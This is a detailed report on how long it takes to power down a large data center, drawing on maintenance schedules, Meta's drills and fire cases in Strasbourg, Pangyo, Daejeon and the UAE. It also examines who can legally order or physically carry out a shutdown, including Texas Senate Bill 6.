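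If the cooling stops while the equipment is still running, staff can no longer choose when to shut it down. During a campus power failure in March 2025, a generator protected the computing center at Texas Tech University (2025), but the campus chilled-water system failed and staff had to shut down all the equipment.

Staff then switch each generator's controls from automatic to off. They do this before opening the utility breakers because the loss of grid voltage would otherwise start the engines and make the switchboards live again within about a minute, possibly with people working on them.

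At each UPS, the crew opens the input, output, bypass and battery breakers. If the crew left the battery breakers closed and only 1 MW of equipment were still drawing power, batteries that last five minutes at full load could keep that equipment running for up to eight hours.

At a site with its own power plant, operators also have to stop the turbines, engines or fuel cells. The shaft of a large gas turbine can bend if it doesn't keep turning slowly as it cools, so the plant may need a small power supply for hours after it stops generating.

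The utility feeds stay connected until this point because they power the lights and ventilation that the crews need. Workers then open the breakers on both feeds and lock them open. In this practice, called lockout-tagout, each worker attaches a personal padlock and a tag with their name, and nobody can close the breaker until every worker has removed their own lock.

HPE's *Power Off Compute Cabinets* warns that the 480-volt bars in a liquid-cooled cabinet stay live after staff turn off its breakers. Only disconnecting the building's supply removes that voltage.

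### Published durations

The supercomputing centers announce when each stage of a maintenance shutdown will begin. Hartman-Baker's *NERSC Sitewide Power Outage, January 27-February 1, 2025* covers the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California, which runs the Perlmutter supercomputer. Livermore Computing, at another Californian national laboratory, published a plan for two of its buildings in 2016. Only Harvard's 2025 schedule comes with confirmation that the work finished on time, in FASRC's *2025 MGHPCC power downtime June 2-4, 2025* (2025).

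| Shutdown | From first systems down to power off | Power off | From start of power-up to normal service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore, 2016 (plan) | 15 hours | 35 hours | 18 hours |
| Harvard, 2024 (plan) | About two days, with other maintenance | One day | 8 hours |
| Harvard, 2025 (completed) | About a day | About a day | Less than a day |
| NERSC, 2025 (plan) | About a day | Three days | Up to a day and a half |

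These times are much longer than the work requires. The centers start shutting down during one working day and cut the power on a later one, so their schedules include a night when little may be happening. Some also use the outage for other jobs. NERSC added a long check of a file system, which had to finish before users could return. Harvard's 2025 outage took 72 hours, and FASRC planned for the same in *2026 MGHPCC power downtime June 16-18, 2026* (2026). In *MGHPCC (Holyoke) Annual Power Shutdown*, the New England Research Cloud, another service at Holyoke, reserved a full week in June 2026 for the outage and other maintenance, though its staff did not expect to need all of it.

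The times for separate steps give a better estimate of the minimum shutdown time. Stopping the jobs reduces power use within seconds, and halting the servers takes minutes. De-energizing an entire large site probably takes hours, because people have to walk to hundreds of breakers, but neither the supercomputing centers nor Meta gives a time for that step alone.

### Coming back

Staff restart the site in reverse order, bringing back power and cooling first, then the network, storage and management servers, and finally the compute servers. On NVIDIA's GPU racks, they wait at least two minutes for the management controllers to start and two more for the switches. They check the switches before turning on any compute servers. NVIDIA's *System Control and Configuration* explains that starting the compute servers first can cause communication faults and force staff to restart the servers.

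A single rack can therefore be ready in well under an hour if nothing is wrong. A whole site takes much longer because its programs depend on one another. Twine depends on several services, and if one of them needs Twine to start it, neither can start. This rarely matters during normal operation because both are already running. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes automated tests that look for such loops before new software goes into use, and a recovery kit that can start Twine's own services if a loop gets through.

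When the programs start, caches are empty and databases still have to catch up on changes made elsewhere. Some hardware will also need attention. HPE warns that a coolant level close to the minimum can cause a fault at power-up, so its staff check the level before the shutdown. Based on restarts at the supercomputing centers, restarting the example site should take at least eight hours and possibly more than a day.

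### Meta's drills

Meta has tested both planned and sudden shutdowns on its regions. The planned drills, called Power Storms, began in the winter of 2022, when the company feared that a European grid operator might ask one of its data centers to shed 50 to 100 percent of its load. Meta had disconnected regions from its network before, but it had never powered one down. A full-size region has five or six buildings and up to 150 MW of server load, 50 percent more than the example site.

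In a Power Storm, Meta's engineers assume they have a few hours' notice. They move traffic away from the region, stop every program, power down all the servers and then restore the region. The engineers worried as much about the restart as the shutdown, because a region that took too long to recover would be little different from one lost for good.

In the later drills, engineers give no notice and take no protective steps before creating a power fault that cuts off the entire region at once. They wait about as long as a real response would take before setting Meta's global systems to stop sending work there. Meta tried this first in regions that were not yet in use and in copies of production regions, then in small new regions, and finally in large ones that held storage, AI and data warehouse workloads. Most of the drills tested storage and databases. Meta still has to extend them to regions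 serving live user traffic.

Even in these drills, the racks have some protection because each has batteries that last a few minutes, according to Facebook (now Meta). The company's *Power Loss Siren* (2021) describes a system that detects when a rack has switched to its batteries and warns the programs running there. The programs can then use the remaining minutes to copy data from memory to permanent storage or hand their work to another server. The drills therefore test a shutdown in which servers get a few minutes of warning, even though the region loses its power supply suddenly.

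Before starting, Meta decided that it would accept brief service errors and a limited number of rack failures, but not the loss of stored data or permanent damage to the building's electrical or cooling plant. Meta reports that the tests on large regions succeeded, though not entirely smoothly. It does not say how many racks failed or how long any region took to recover.

### Whether a fast shutdown damages hardware

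Texas regulators wanted a planned AI data center to be able to stop drawing grid power within 30 minutes in an emergency. According to Latitude Media's *How a Crusoe-Google campus became Texas' co-location test case*, Crusoe replied that it needed at least an hour to avoid "cascading hardware failures across server clusters" and permanent loss of work. The article cites no test results to support this, and Crusoe had a commercial interest in a looser rule.

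The claim combines several risks, and the extra half hour would affect them differently. One is thermal shock, in which parts crack or loosen because they cool too quickly. But a chip's heat output drops within a fraction of a second when its job stops, whether the whole site takes 30 minutes or 60 to shut down. Training already causes similar drops whenever thousands of chips pause together. Turning the chips off completely lets them cool further, from idle to room temperature, but this happens in a slow shutdown too.

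Losing coolant while the chips are still working would be more serious. Keeping the pumps running until the servers have halted prevents this, and half an hour is enough time.

Components can also fail when the power returns. A disk or power supply that has run for years may not start again, and restarting thousands of machines will reveal many such faults at once. Meta's allowance for rack failures suggests that its engineers expect some of these faults. A slower shutdown would do little to prevent them, because the stress comes from cooling down and starting up. NVIDIA also treats complete power-offs as routine. It tells customers to restart a rack by halting the servers and then cutting the rack's power, unless the release notes give a different method.

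A training job given 30 minutes' notice should have time to save an extra checkpoint and would lose almost no work. If a job cannot save on request, an hour's notice would probably preserve no more work than half an hour's.

Meta's drills are the strongest evidence against Crusoe's claim, since Meta cut power to large regions, including AI workloads, with far less than 30 minutes' warning and recovered them. The drills do not prove that every site could do the same, because Meta spent years changing its software and has batteries in every rack. A new operator without either could have a much worse first attempt. Operators still prefer an orderly shutdown when they can have one. NREL's *Recent Outages* (2024) reports that the laboratory, a US government center in Colorado, powered off its supercomputers in advance when its utility warned that high winds might interrupt the supply.

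The evidence that sites need preparation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they need an hour. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, the Texas regulators held that the grid's needs outweigh concerns about one site's hardware. That decision did not settle the technical question. Their rule also covers only grid power, so a site with enough generators could comply without shutting down any servers.

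### Confirming that the site is off

Each way of checking that a data center is off covers only some of its equipment. During what it called a "sitewide power outage" in January 2025, NERSC planned to keep its archive, file system and several online services running on generators throughout. Someone who checked only the supercomputer or the grid supply would have concluded that the whole center was off.

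The most reliable check is a voltage test at the equipment. A qualified worker tries the meter on a source known to be live, measures between the conductors and from each conductor to ground, and then tries the meter on the live source again. The worker repeats the trial because a meter that broke during the test would also read zero. American workplace safety rules require these trials for circuits above 600 volts, and many employers require them at lower voltages too. The rules also bar workers from relying on push buttons or interlocks alone to de-energize a circuit, so pressing an emergency power off (EPO) button is not enough.

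A voltage test shows only whether one point is live at the moment of the test. Crews at the example site would therefore have to test each of the 40 power pods at several points and keep the locks on for the results to remain valid. Direct current needs particular care because the common pen-shaped testers, which sense voltage without touching the wire, detect only alternating current and would show nothing beside a live 800-volt direct-current conductor.

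Breaker positions are quicker to check but less reliable. A large breaker has a separate contact for each of its three conductors, and one can stick or weld shut while the flag on the front shows "open". Workers can pull many of these breakers partly out of the cabinet to separate them from the live bars. A position shown on a control-room screen is even less reliable because it also depends on a sensor and a network.

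Software reports are useful while the servers are shutting down, but they are poor evidence that the servers are off. In HPE's sample output, one server's power state is "undefined" and its management connection is "unavailable". That server might be off or running with a broken connection. GPUs also report their own power use, and *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an error of about 5 percent for NVIDIA's readings. That is accurate enough to tell a busy chip from an idle one, but a chip that sends no reading has not necessarily lost power.

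| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage test | No voltage at the tested point | Other circuits; a source that reconnects later |
| Breaker position | The supply route is probably open | A stuck contact; a bypass; power from the other side |
| Server status | Which machines still respond | Machines that run without a network connection |
| Utility meter | Power taken from the grid | Generators, batteries and on-site power plants |
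| Generator exhaust, heat and noise | Engines or turbines are running | Batteries; fuel cells, which burn nothing |
| Heat from cooling equipment | Large loads inside | A few racks; heat piped to another building |
| Satellite heat images | A large change across the site | Small loads; anything under cloud or between passes |

People without access to the building have to rely on the last four. A utility meter is precise, but it would read zero after a complete shutdown, just as it did when the Virginia data centers switched to diesel. Exhaust helps to tell the two apart, but it can also make a site that is off look like it is running, since operators regularly run their engines for tests.

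Heat is difficult to hide because a site with 100 MW of IT load has to release about 100 MW through its cooling towers or outdoor fans. A thermal camera near the fence should detect the difference when they stop. Satellite images show much less detail. The American Landsat satellites measure heat in squares about 100 meters across, so a large data center building covers only a few of them. The two Landsat satellites now in service together pass over a given place about once every eight days. A sunlit roof can also be warm when nothing is running beneath it.

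Measuring grid power and engine activity together can give an outside observer quite strong evidence that a site's computers are off. Suppose the example site takes no grid power and runs no engines for 24 hours. Its batteries hold 8.3 MWh, so they could have supplied an average of at most about 350 kilowatts, enough for three or four racks. This calculation would fail at a site with large smoothing batteries, fuel cells, solar panels or a cable from a neighboring building, so the observer also needs a list of the site's power sources. Even then, the observer could conclude only that the computers were almost certainly off, not that the site was de-energized.

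### A timed plan for the example site

The plan below assumes that ten crews of two are on site and that each device takes five minutes to open and lock. The site has 160 UPS modules by the Argonne ratios, which would take the crews 80 minutes. The 44 generators would take about 22 minutes. Three voltage tests in each of the 40 pods, at five minutes each, would take an hour. These are estimates for an invented site, and a real crew would need to replace them with times from a drill.

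| Step | Orderly shutdown (hours:minutes) | Hurried shutdown (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new jobs and move users' requests elsewhere | 0:00–1:00 | 0:00, with some requests failing |
| Save and stop the running jobs | 1:00–1:15 | 0:00–0:05 |
| Halt the compute servers, then storage | 1:15–2:15 | 0:05–0:15 |
| Save settings, then halt the network and management servers | 2:15–2:45 | 0:15–0:20 |
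| Let the hardware cool, then stop the cooling | 2:45–3:15 | 0:20–0:30 |
| Turn off and lock the generators | 3:15–3:40 | 0:00–0:25, alongside the steps above |
| Open the UPS and battery breakers | 3:40–5:00 | 0:25–1:45 |
| Open and lock both utility feeds | 5:00–5:15 | 1:45–1:50 |
| Test for voltage | 5:15–6:15 | 1:50–2:50 |

The hurried plan stops the jobs in five minutes and the computers in 20, and would de-energize the site in just under three hours. It saves time mainly by giving the software less time to finish and by sending crews to the generators at the start. Turning off the generators early reduces the site's protection, but if the grid failed while the jobs were saving, the batteries could still carry the full load for five minutes. Servers still running at the deadline would lose power anyway, and some of their files might need repair.

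After half an hour, the computers and cooling would be off and the site would be drawing very little power from the grid. If the only aim were to relieve the grid, as in Texas, staff could disconnect the utility feeds at that point and shut down the UPS units later.

How long the electrical work takes depends heavily on how many people are available. With three crews instead of ten, as might be the case at night, the computers could still stop in 20 minutes, but de-energizing the site would take about nine hours.

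## Cases in which whole data centers were powered off

The plan for the example site assumes an undamaged building and crews who know where every breaker is. The best-documented real shutdowns happened during fires, when firefighters want the power off before they spray water. Since 2021, people have turned off a whole data center, or all the computers in one, because of a fire in at least four places: Strasbourg in France, Pangyo and Daejeon in South Korea, and the United Arab Emirates.

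The Strasbourg case has the most detailed public timeline. The grid supply stayed on for 52 minutes after the order to cut it, and the burning building still had electricity 24 minutes after the grid supply went off.

### Strasbourg, March 10, 2021

OVHcloud, a French company that rents out servers, had four working buildings in Strasbourg and a fifth under construction. Two 20 kV lines brought in grid power, and diesel generators and lead batteries provided backup. The fire broke out almost simultaneously in a UPS and its batteries, which were in separate rooms of a building called SBG2. The times below come from *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022) by BEA-RI, the French government's bureau for investigating industrial accidents.

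| Time, a.m. | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:35 | The first alarm sounds in SBG2 |
| 12:52 | The fire service alerts the local grid operator |
| 12:58 | The order goes out to cut the site's power |
| 12:59 | The first fire crew arrives and finds electric arcs in a power room |
| 1:13 | OVHcloud staff turn off the backup supplies in SBG2 |
| 1:27 | The grid operator's team arrives |
| 1:28 | OVHcloud staff turn off the backup supplies in the other three buildings |
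| 1:50 | The grid operator disconnects the site by remote control |
| 2:14 | SBG2 still has current |
| 3:28 | The fire service records no more current on the site |

OVHcloud's site had no main switch that was easy to reach in a fire, and its substations were close to the burning building. Before its team arrived, the grid operator declined to work in the substation that fed SBG2 because OVHcloud owned it. Once on site, the team could not get permission to open the breakers there because of the danger. The operator then cut the supply from a substation farther up the network.

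Cutting the grid supply remotely at the first call would have disconnected it almost an hour sooner. This would have brought little benefit for much of that hour, because the generators would have supplied the site until OVHcloud's staff turned off the backup supplies, at 1:13 in SBG2 and 1:28 in the rest of the site. After that, the grid kept SBG2 live for another 37 minutes and the rest of the site for another 22.

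After 1:50, only the batteries were still supplying power. Nobody knew exactly how long they would last, and the grid operator estimated about 20 minutes. BEA-RI treats the 2:14 entry as confirming this estimate, but that entry records current 24 minutes after the cut, so the batteries probably lasted somewhat longer than estimated. Perhaps this was because the fire was destroying the machines they powered.

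BEA-RI estimates that the site was electrically safe from about 2:30, when crews began using water on a large scale. The fire service recorded this almost an hour later. The current may have stopped well before anyone recorded it, so cutting the power took between an hour and a half and two and a half hours from the order.

By 2:00, all of SBG2 was on fire. BEA-RI lists the slow power cut among the reasons, along with the building's design, the lack of automatic extinguishers and a shortage of water. A faster cut could have let the crews protect the neighboring buildings sooner, but it might not have saved SBG2, because they realized early that its design would not let them contain the fire.

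The fire also destroyed four of the twelve rooms in another building, SBG1. At the worst point, about 3.6 million websites were unavailable. More than two months later, when DatacenterDynamics published *Clearing the smoke when fire strikes*, OVHcloud was still working to restore customers' servers. The company had decided not to reopen SBG1, and the other two buildings at the site had been offline "for an extended period".

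### Pangyo, October 15, 2022

A year and a half later, lithium-ion batteries caught fire in the third basement of a data center that SK C&C operated in Pangyo, south of Seoul. The building housed servers for Kakao, which runs South Korea's dominant messaging app, and for Naver, another large internet company. The building's gas extinguishers did not work on the batteries, which heated the nearby UPS equipment, according to *All stakeholders blamed for Kakao server shutdown*, Daum News' account of the science ministry's investigation.

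EPRI's *Failure Event*, an entry in a database of battery accidents, reports that the fire department cut power to the building. The fire may already have cut some of it. The backup supply was in the same room as the batteries, and Daum News' *ICT Ministry completes its probe of Kakao service outage* reports that the servers lost their main and backup power together. Neither account of the ministry's findings gives the time of the cut, so the Pangyo case helps little in estimating how fast a crew can de-energize a building.

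Firefighters put the fire out at 11:45 p.m., and power was back at about 5 a.m. on October 19, more than three days later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT*. That was probably when the last part of the supply returned, since Kakao had restored 12,000 of its 32,000 servers there by October 16, as an executive says in The Korea Times' *Kakao on track to fully restore services after fire* (2022).

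Kakao's services took 127.5 hours to recover fully. Naver restored most of its main services within 12 hours, and some within 20 minutes, because it could run them from other data centers. Kakao also had a backup system elsewhere, but the tool for authorizing its use ran on the servers in Pangyo. The length of each company's outage therefore depended at least as much on how it had arranged its software as on how long the building had no power.

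### Daejeon, September 26, 2025

Because of the Pangyo fire, officials at the National Information Resources Service, which runs the South Korean government's data centers, decided to move the lithium batteries in its Daejeon building away from the servers. Workers were moving them when a battery caught fire. They had not fully disconnected the battery racks or properly insulated the cable ends, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), which summarizes a report by the state auditor. The resulting fire led to the shutdown of 709 government computer systems.

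South Korea's national AI strategy committee gives the official timeline in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), its plan for rebuilding government computing. The fire began at about 8:15 p.m. Power to the burning room, 7-1, went off at 11:02 p.m., nearly three hours later. All the site's systems were shut down between 2:50 and 6:20 the next morning, the last of them about ten hours after the fire began.

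The government ordered the full shutdown because the fire had disrupted the air conditioning and officials feared that servers in other rooms would overheat, as a deputy minister explains in The Asia Business Daily's *Proactive Shutdown to Safeguard Information Systems*. The fire directly damaged 96 systems, and officials shut down another 551 as a precaution, according to the same newspaper's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway*. These figures are from an early count of 647 systems, which officials later raised to 709.

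The timeline records the computers stopping but does not mention anyone disconnecting the building's utility feeds, so there is no evidence that the whole site was ever de-energized. Crews had to deal with the batteries separately, and removed all 384 burned units from the building on September 27.

The hurried shutdown in Daejeon may have damaged some hardware. In The Asia Business Daily's *87 Administrative Systems Restored*, the agency's director, Lee Jaeyong, says that staff cut power to some systems out of order, which can stress components, and that they sometimes had to replace parts during the restart. Four days after the fire began, only 87 of the 647 systems were working again.

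This gives some support to Crusoe's warning about fast shutdowns, but Lee also said that smoke or heat might have damaged sensitive parts, and gave no figures for how much each cause contributed. Old equipment may also have contributed. The committee found that 45 percent of the equipment behind the government's most important systems had passed its intended service life, though that figure covers public bodies generally, not just Daejeon. "Fast" is also relative here, since the official timeline puts the start of the shutdown more than six hours into the fire, although officials said they had cut the power to the undamaged rooms immediately.

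The cooling returned at 5:30 a.m. on September 28, the network that morning, and the first systems that evening. By November 14, the agency had restored 693 systems, all in the original building. The last 16 had to move to another city, and the work ended on December 30, after 95 days. The agency ran no systems at two sites at once, and the auditor found that it began with the worst-damaged rooms instead of the most important services. These problems, which had little to do with how staff cut the power, caused much of the delay. Twelve of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore.

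### United Arab Emirates, March 1, 2026

At about 4:30 p.m. local time, objects struck an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Iranian missiles and drones were hitting targets in and around Dubai that day, but Amazon did not confirm to 404 Media that the events were connected (*Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*).

AWS wrote on its status page that the fire department "shut off power to the facility and generators" while fighting the fire. At 9:41 p.m., more than five hours after the strike, AWS was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*.

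The status messages do not show how long it took to cut the power. AWS was already reporting a "localized power issue" at 5:19 p.m., but the impact itself could have caused that. The messages also do not mention the UPS batteries. The fire department dealt with both the grid and the generators, and the operator could not restart its own building without outside approval.

### Comparing the four cases

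| | Strasbourg | Pangyo | Daejeon | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Fire service | Fire service, according to EPRI | Government officials, for the full shutdown | Fire service |
| How the power went off | Staff disabled the backup, then the grid operator cut the supply remotely | Fire crews cut the building's supply, and fire may have disabled some of it | One room lost power, then staff shut down all the systems | Fire crews shut off the grid supply and generators |
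| Time taken | 52 minutes from the order to the grid cut, and 92 to 150 minutes to the end of all current | No time in the press accounts | 2 hours 47 minutes from the fire to the room's cut, and 10 hours to the last system | No time from AWS |
| What stayed live | Batteries, for at least 24 minutes after the grid cut | Unclear | The other rooms, for more than six hours | Unclear |
| Recovery | Two buildings never reopened, and two were off for "an extended period" | Power in just over three days, Kakao's services in 127.5 hours | 49 days for most systems, 95 for all | Still off after five hours |

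The table counts Strasbourg's time from an order to cut the power and Daejeon's from the start of the fire. The Daejeon timeline doesn't show when the decision to shut everything down was made. The last computer there stopped ten hours after the fire began, but the shutdown itself took three and a half hours.

### What made the cuts slow or incomplete

At Strasbourg, OVHcloud's staff could disable the generators and the grid operator could disconnect the lines, but the fire service could do neither alone. BEA-RI concluded that duplicate supplies and backup generators, though essential in normal operation, can hinder firefighters if a site has no emergency procedure and no simple way to disable them. A main switch in a safe place would have removed the need for the grid operator. The batteries would still have been a problem, because staff could not safely enter a burning room to disconnect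 them.

In South Korea, the batteries were also too close to other equipment. If batteries have their own room with no cables passing through it, crews can flood that room while the rest of the building stays on. At Pangyo, the fire-control system could not identify which areas needed water, which may be why nobody cut the power to those areas alone. In June 2025, nearly 70 percent of the facilities running the most important public systems had no separate battery room. In February 2026, the government revised its rules for public data centers to require fire-resistant walls between batteries and both the computers and the UPS units, and to ban power cables in battery rooms.

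Firefighters can also lose time learning what is in the building. At Daejeon, they found out 54 minutes after dispatch that the lithium batteries and servers were in the same room, a lawmaker said in The Asia Business Daily's *Acting Fire Agency Chief* (2025). The fire service's file on the building did not mention lithium batteries, and the crews struggled to get the building's drawings.

An inspection might have prevented this. Five months before the fire, the National Fire Agency decided to inspect the site, but an official at the site refused to allow it because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). Operators have good reasons to keep their electrical drawings private, but they can still share them with the local fire service. Strasbourg's fire service had no prepared plan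 for the OVHcloud site either.

It is harder to establish how much operators delayed the power cuts because they were reluctant to stop services. The strongest evidence comes from Daejeon. Under the agency's manual, staff were supposed to cut the computer room's power as an early step, but the auditor found that they had not done so before firefighters arrived. Staff also asked the firefighters not to spray water on the equipment because they feared it would damage the network. The auditor's findings do not establish whether staff left the power on for the same reason or simply failed to follow the manual.

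At Strasbourg, OVHcloud's staff showed little sign of reluctance to cut the power, and had turned off all the backup supplies within 30 minutes of the order. In a formal reply to BEA-RI, however, OVH (2022) stressed that cutting a data center's power directly affects thousands of customers. The company said it had since introduced emergency procedures for cutting power quickly and rewritten its electrical documents so that fire crews could understand them. It was also working on remote cut-offs for separate zones, so that customers outside the affected area would keep their service.

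Zone controls could make staff more willing to cut power, because each cut would disrupt less, but a site that installs them still needs one reachable way to cut all power.

### How often data centers catch fire

Statistics count fires and outages, only some of which end with a whole site losing power. After the Strasbourg fire, DCD reported that Uptime Institute had details of 25 data center fires over many years. Fourteen came from public records and the other 11 only from a database of incidents reported by Uptime's members. Both sources may have missed other fires. Staff isolate and put out most data center fires quickly, so even a complete count of fires would overstate the number of emergency shutdowns.

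Uptime Institute's *Major data center fire highlights criticality of IT services* (2022) also gives a count of 14, but for high-profile outages since 2020 that became public and resulted from a fire or a fire-suppression system. That is about five a year worldwide. The count can include outages in which a suppression system stopped the computers without any fire. Uptime found that fires were not becoming more frequent relative to the number of data centers or their IT load.

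DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* uses more recent data from the Energy Incident Register, which point to a rising total. This is consistent with Uptime's finding, which covers an earlier period and adjusts for the industry's size. The newer figure combines fires with power failures, so it doesn't show whether fires alone have doubled. Some of the increase may reflect the number of new data centers.

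None of these counts is enough to reliably estimate how often emergency de-energizations happen. They are clearly rare, with probably a few a year at most reported publicly, but a fire that staff contain in one room may never appear in the news.

### Damaged sites and undamaged ones

The four cases are a poor guide to how long it would take to turn off an undamaged data center. They became well known because the fires were serious, and people had to work around smoke, unsafe rooms and equipment that might already have failed. Fire crews who did not know the buildings made or carried out many of the decisions.

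At an undamaged site, staff could walk to the substation and open the breakers. They would also have the site's drawings, and could disconnect the batteries instead of waiting for them to run down. At Strasbourg, more than half an hour passed between disabling SBG2's backup and cutting its grid supply. Staff with access to the site's own breakers could have done both in minutes.

The example site would still take longer to de-energize than these advantages suggest, because it has more equipment. It has 132 MW of generators, while OVHcloud's 2016 filing for Strasbourg listed 12.5 MW, though that site later grew. The estimate of just under three hours for the example site also includes locking the breakers and testing for voltage. The Strasbourg timeline ends when the fire service recorded no more current, with no mention of either step.

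Planned drills would be a much better guide for planning than fires if the organizations running them recorded how long each power cut took and which equipment stayed on. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a South Korean electricity company, cuts all power to its headquarters without warning to practice moving its computing to a backup site. Since the Daejeon fire, the government has moved to require public bodies with backup systems to hold a realistic recovery drill at least once a year.

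The need to cut the power is usually obvious in a fire, whereas a drill at an undamaged site requires somebody to decide to interrupt services that are working normally. An official at Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power told the government's task force that realistic drills depend on the determination of the organization's head, because they stop services that people are using.

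## Who can order a shutdown and who can carry it out

The people with the legal right to shut down a working data center often can't reach its breakers. A minister may be able to sign an order in a day but must rely on others to carry it out. An engineer on the night shift can cut power to a hall in under a second, but might be fired for doing so without good reason. The speed of a shutdown therefore depends partly on how quickly one organization can get another to act.

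The table describes an American site like the example, with enough backup power for its full load. The details vary by state and contract.

| Actor | What it can lawfully order | What it can cut directly | How fast | Whether the computers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company renting the computers | An end to its own jobs | Its own software | Seconds to minutes | Yes, for its own work |
| Company that owns the servers | Suspension of a customer, if the contract allows it | The servers | Minutes | Yes |
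| Building's owner | A shutdown for safety or under the lease | Everything on site, through its staff | Under a second for a hall with an emergency button, hours to de-energize the site | Yes |
| Duty engineers | Whatever the owner's procedures allow | The same equipment, by hand | The same | Yes |
| Utility control room | Disconnection for safety, under the supply contract or when the grid operator instructs it | The utility feeds | Seconds to minutes after the decision | Not while backup power lasts |
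| Grid operator | Load shedding and other emergency measures | Usually nothing, because utilities own the breakers | Minutes, or up to 30 at one Texas site | Not if the site has its own power |
| Fire commander | Removal of power that endangers people | Some breakers, often with help from staff and the utility | 52 minutes for the grid supply at Strasbourg | Yes, once the backup is off too |
| Utility regulator | Conditions on a site's grid connection | Nothing | Months, usually before the site opens | Depends on the condition |
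| US energy secretary | Emergency changes to how the power system runs | Nothing | Up to three days in recent cases | Not under the 2026 orders for PJM |
| Court | Obedience to an order, or its suspension | Nothing | Hours to more than a year | Depends on the ruling |

An AI company can stop its own work faster than anyone else can, and without affecting other customers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits, but each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has exceeded them.

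The utility and the grid operator control only the grid supply, so cutting it stops the computers only if the backup power fails or runs out. The fire commander has more leverage, because a crew that refuses to spray water near live equipment has good reason to insist on disconnecting the generators and batteries too.

### How leases divide control

Some technology companies own their data centers and run their own software in them, so a single chain of command controls both the software and the breakers. Other companies lease a whole building or use colocation, renting space for their own servers in a building shared with other customers. A cloud customer rents only the use of somebody else's servers and may not know which building they are in.

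Suppose an AI company rents three of the example site's ten halls, and a hospital group keeps its patient records in a fourth. The AI company could stop its own jobs through software. The building's staff could cut power to the AI company's halls by opening at least six power paths, two for each hall, and the hospital's computers would keep running. The utility could disconnect only the whole site. The hospital's hall would then depend on the site's diesel generators, which would also keep the AI company's jobs running.

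Contracts can also make people reluctant to cut power. Colocation agreements typically promise continuous power and make the data center's owner pay if it fails. If an official phoned a site manager and asked them to cut a tenant's power, the manager would probably want to confirm who was calling, see a written order and talk to a lawyer. The official might also have contacted the wrong company, since the building, the utility account and the servers can all be under different names.

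Control of the campus in Abilene, Texas, is divided this way. Crusoe built it, Oracle leases it and supplies the Nvidia chips, and OpenAI runs its models on those chips. OpenAI can stop its own jobs, Oracle can turn off its servers, and the staff who run the electrical plant control the building's breakers. Disconnecting the utility might not stop anything, because the campus also has gas turbines.

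Responsibility is divided among even more companies at another AI data center Crusoe has planned, in Armstrong County, Texas. The data center would share a single grid connection with the neighboring wind farm, which is owned by a company called Goodnight Wind. Google is Crusoe's development partner. In March 2026, Crusoe transferred the data center's assets to a separate company, Ensign Infrastructure, to keep the legal and financial liabilities of the case off its own balance sheet, according to White & Case. The state's shutdown conditions therefore apply to Goodnight Wind and Ensign. If a grid operator wanted the computers off in an emergency, it would not be dealing with Crusoe, which designed the site, and probably not with the company whose programs were running there.

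### Senate Bill 6 in Texas

Texas has gone further than most places in specifying who can make a data center stop using the grid. Most of the state has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) under the supervision of the Public Utility Commission. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) requires the commission to set standards for new or expanded sites whose total load would exceed 75 MW, or a lower threshold if the commission finds one necessary. The example site, at 120 MW, would be well above the 75 MW threshold.

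The law contains four separate ways to reduce a site's demand.

| Provision | Sites it covers | What the site does | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup or curtailment | New or expanded sites above 75 MW with backup for at least half their demand | Runs its backup generators or reduces its load | "Reasonable notice" |
| Firm load shed | Most customers connected at transmission voltage after 2025 | Accepts a cut by the utility | None specified |
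| Paid reduction | Volunteers of 75 MW or more | Reduces demand until the emergency ends or a safe recall | At least 24 hours |
| Sharing a connection with an existing power plant | New sites above 75 MW | Meets conditions that the commission sets for each case | Depends on the conditions |

Firm load shed, commonly called a rolling blackout, means deliberately disconnecting customers who have paid for an uninterrupted supply, to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Under Senate Bill 6, the utility must have a procedure for cutting off a new transmission-voltage customer during firm load shed, and the necessary equipment must be in place before the customer connects. The utility must talk to the customer "to the extent feasible" so they can reduce the load together. This provision has no 75 MW threshold, but it exempts certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities. It also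 doesn't apply to sites that connected before 2026, so ERCOT's strongest authority over data centers doesn't cover the older ones.

The backup provision applies earlier in an emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market. ERCOT can then have the utility require a site either to run its backup generators or to reduce its load, and the customer chooses which. A company with working generators would presumably start them to keep its computers on. But the provision doesn't let a site break emissions limits, so a site that had used up the hours its generators are permitted to run might have to reduce its load.

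When the law was signed, Utility Dive described it as pairing mandatory curtailment with a voluntary program. Sites that volunteer are paid and get at least a day's notice, so they could move their work elsewhere before the power drops. In a firm load shed, a site might get no warning beyond a phone call.

### The July 2026 order on the Crusoe data center

The Armstrong County data center was the first major test of the rules for sites that share a connection with a power plant. The proposed building would draw 260 MW and share its connection with a wind farm that can produce 265.5 MW. Another Crusoe data center, of 265 MW, was already due to use the same connection. In April the commission had required that data center to be able to shed its load within 30 minutes.

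Crusoe and its partners argued that one such obligation was enough. They called having two double counting, since the data centers would together have to give up 525.5 MW in an emergency, about twice what the wind farm can produce. They said the law was meant only to replace the generation the grid lost when a data center began using the wind farm's output.

ERCOT answered that a developer could otherwise attach an enormous data center to a small generator and leave most of the load outside the grid operator's control. At the time, ERCOT had pending requests for more than 233 GW of large loads.

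The commission sided with ERCOT, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose the wind farm is producing 200 MW when an emergency begins. If only the first data center disconnects, the second uses all 200 MW and takes another 60 MW from the grid, so the grid gains nothing from the wind farm. If both disconnect, all 200 MW goes to other customers.

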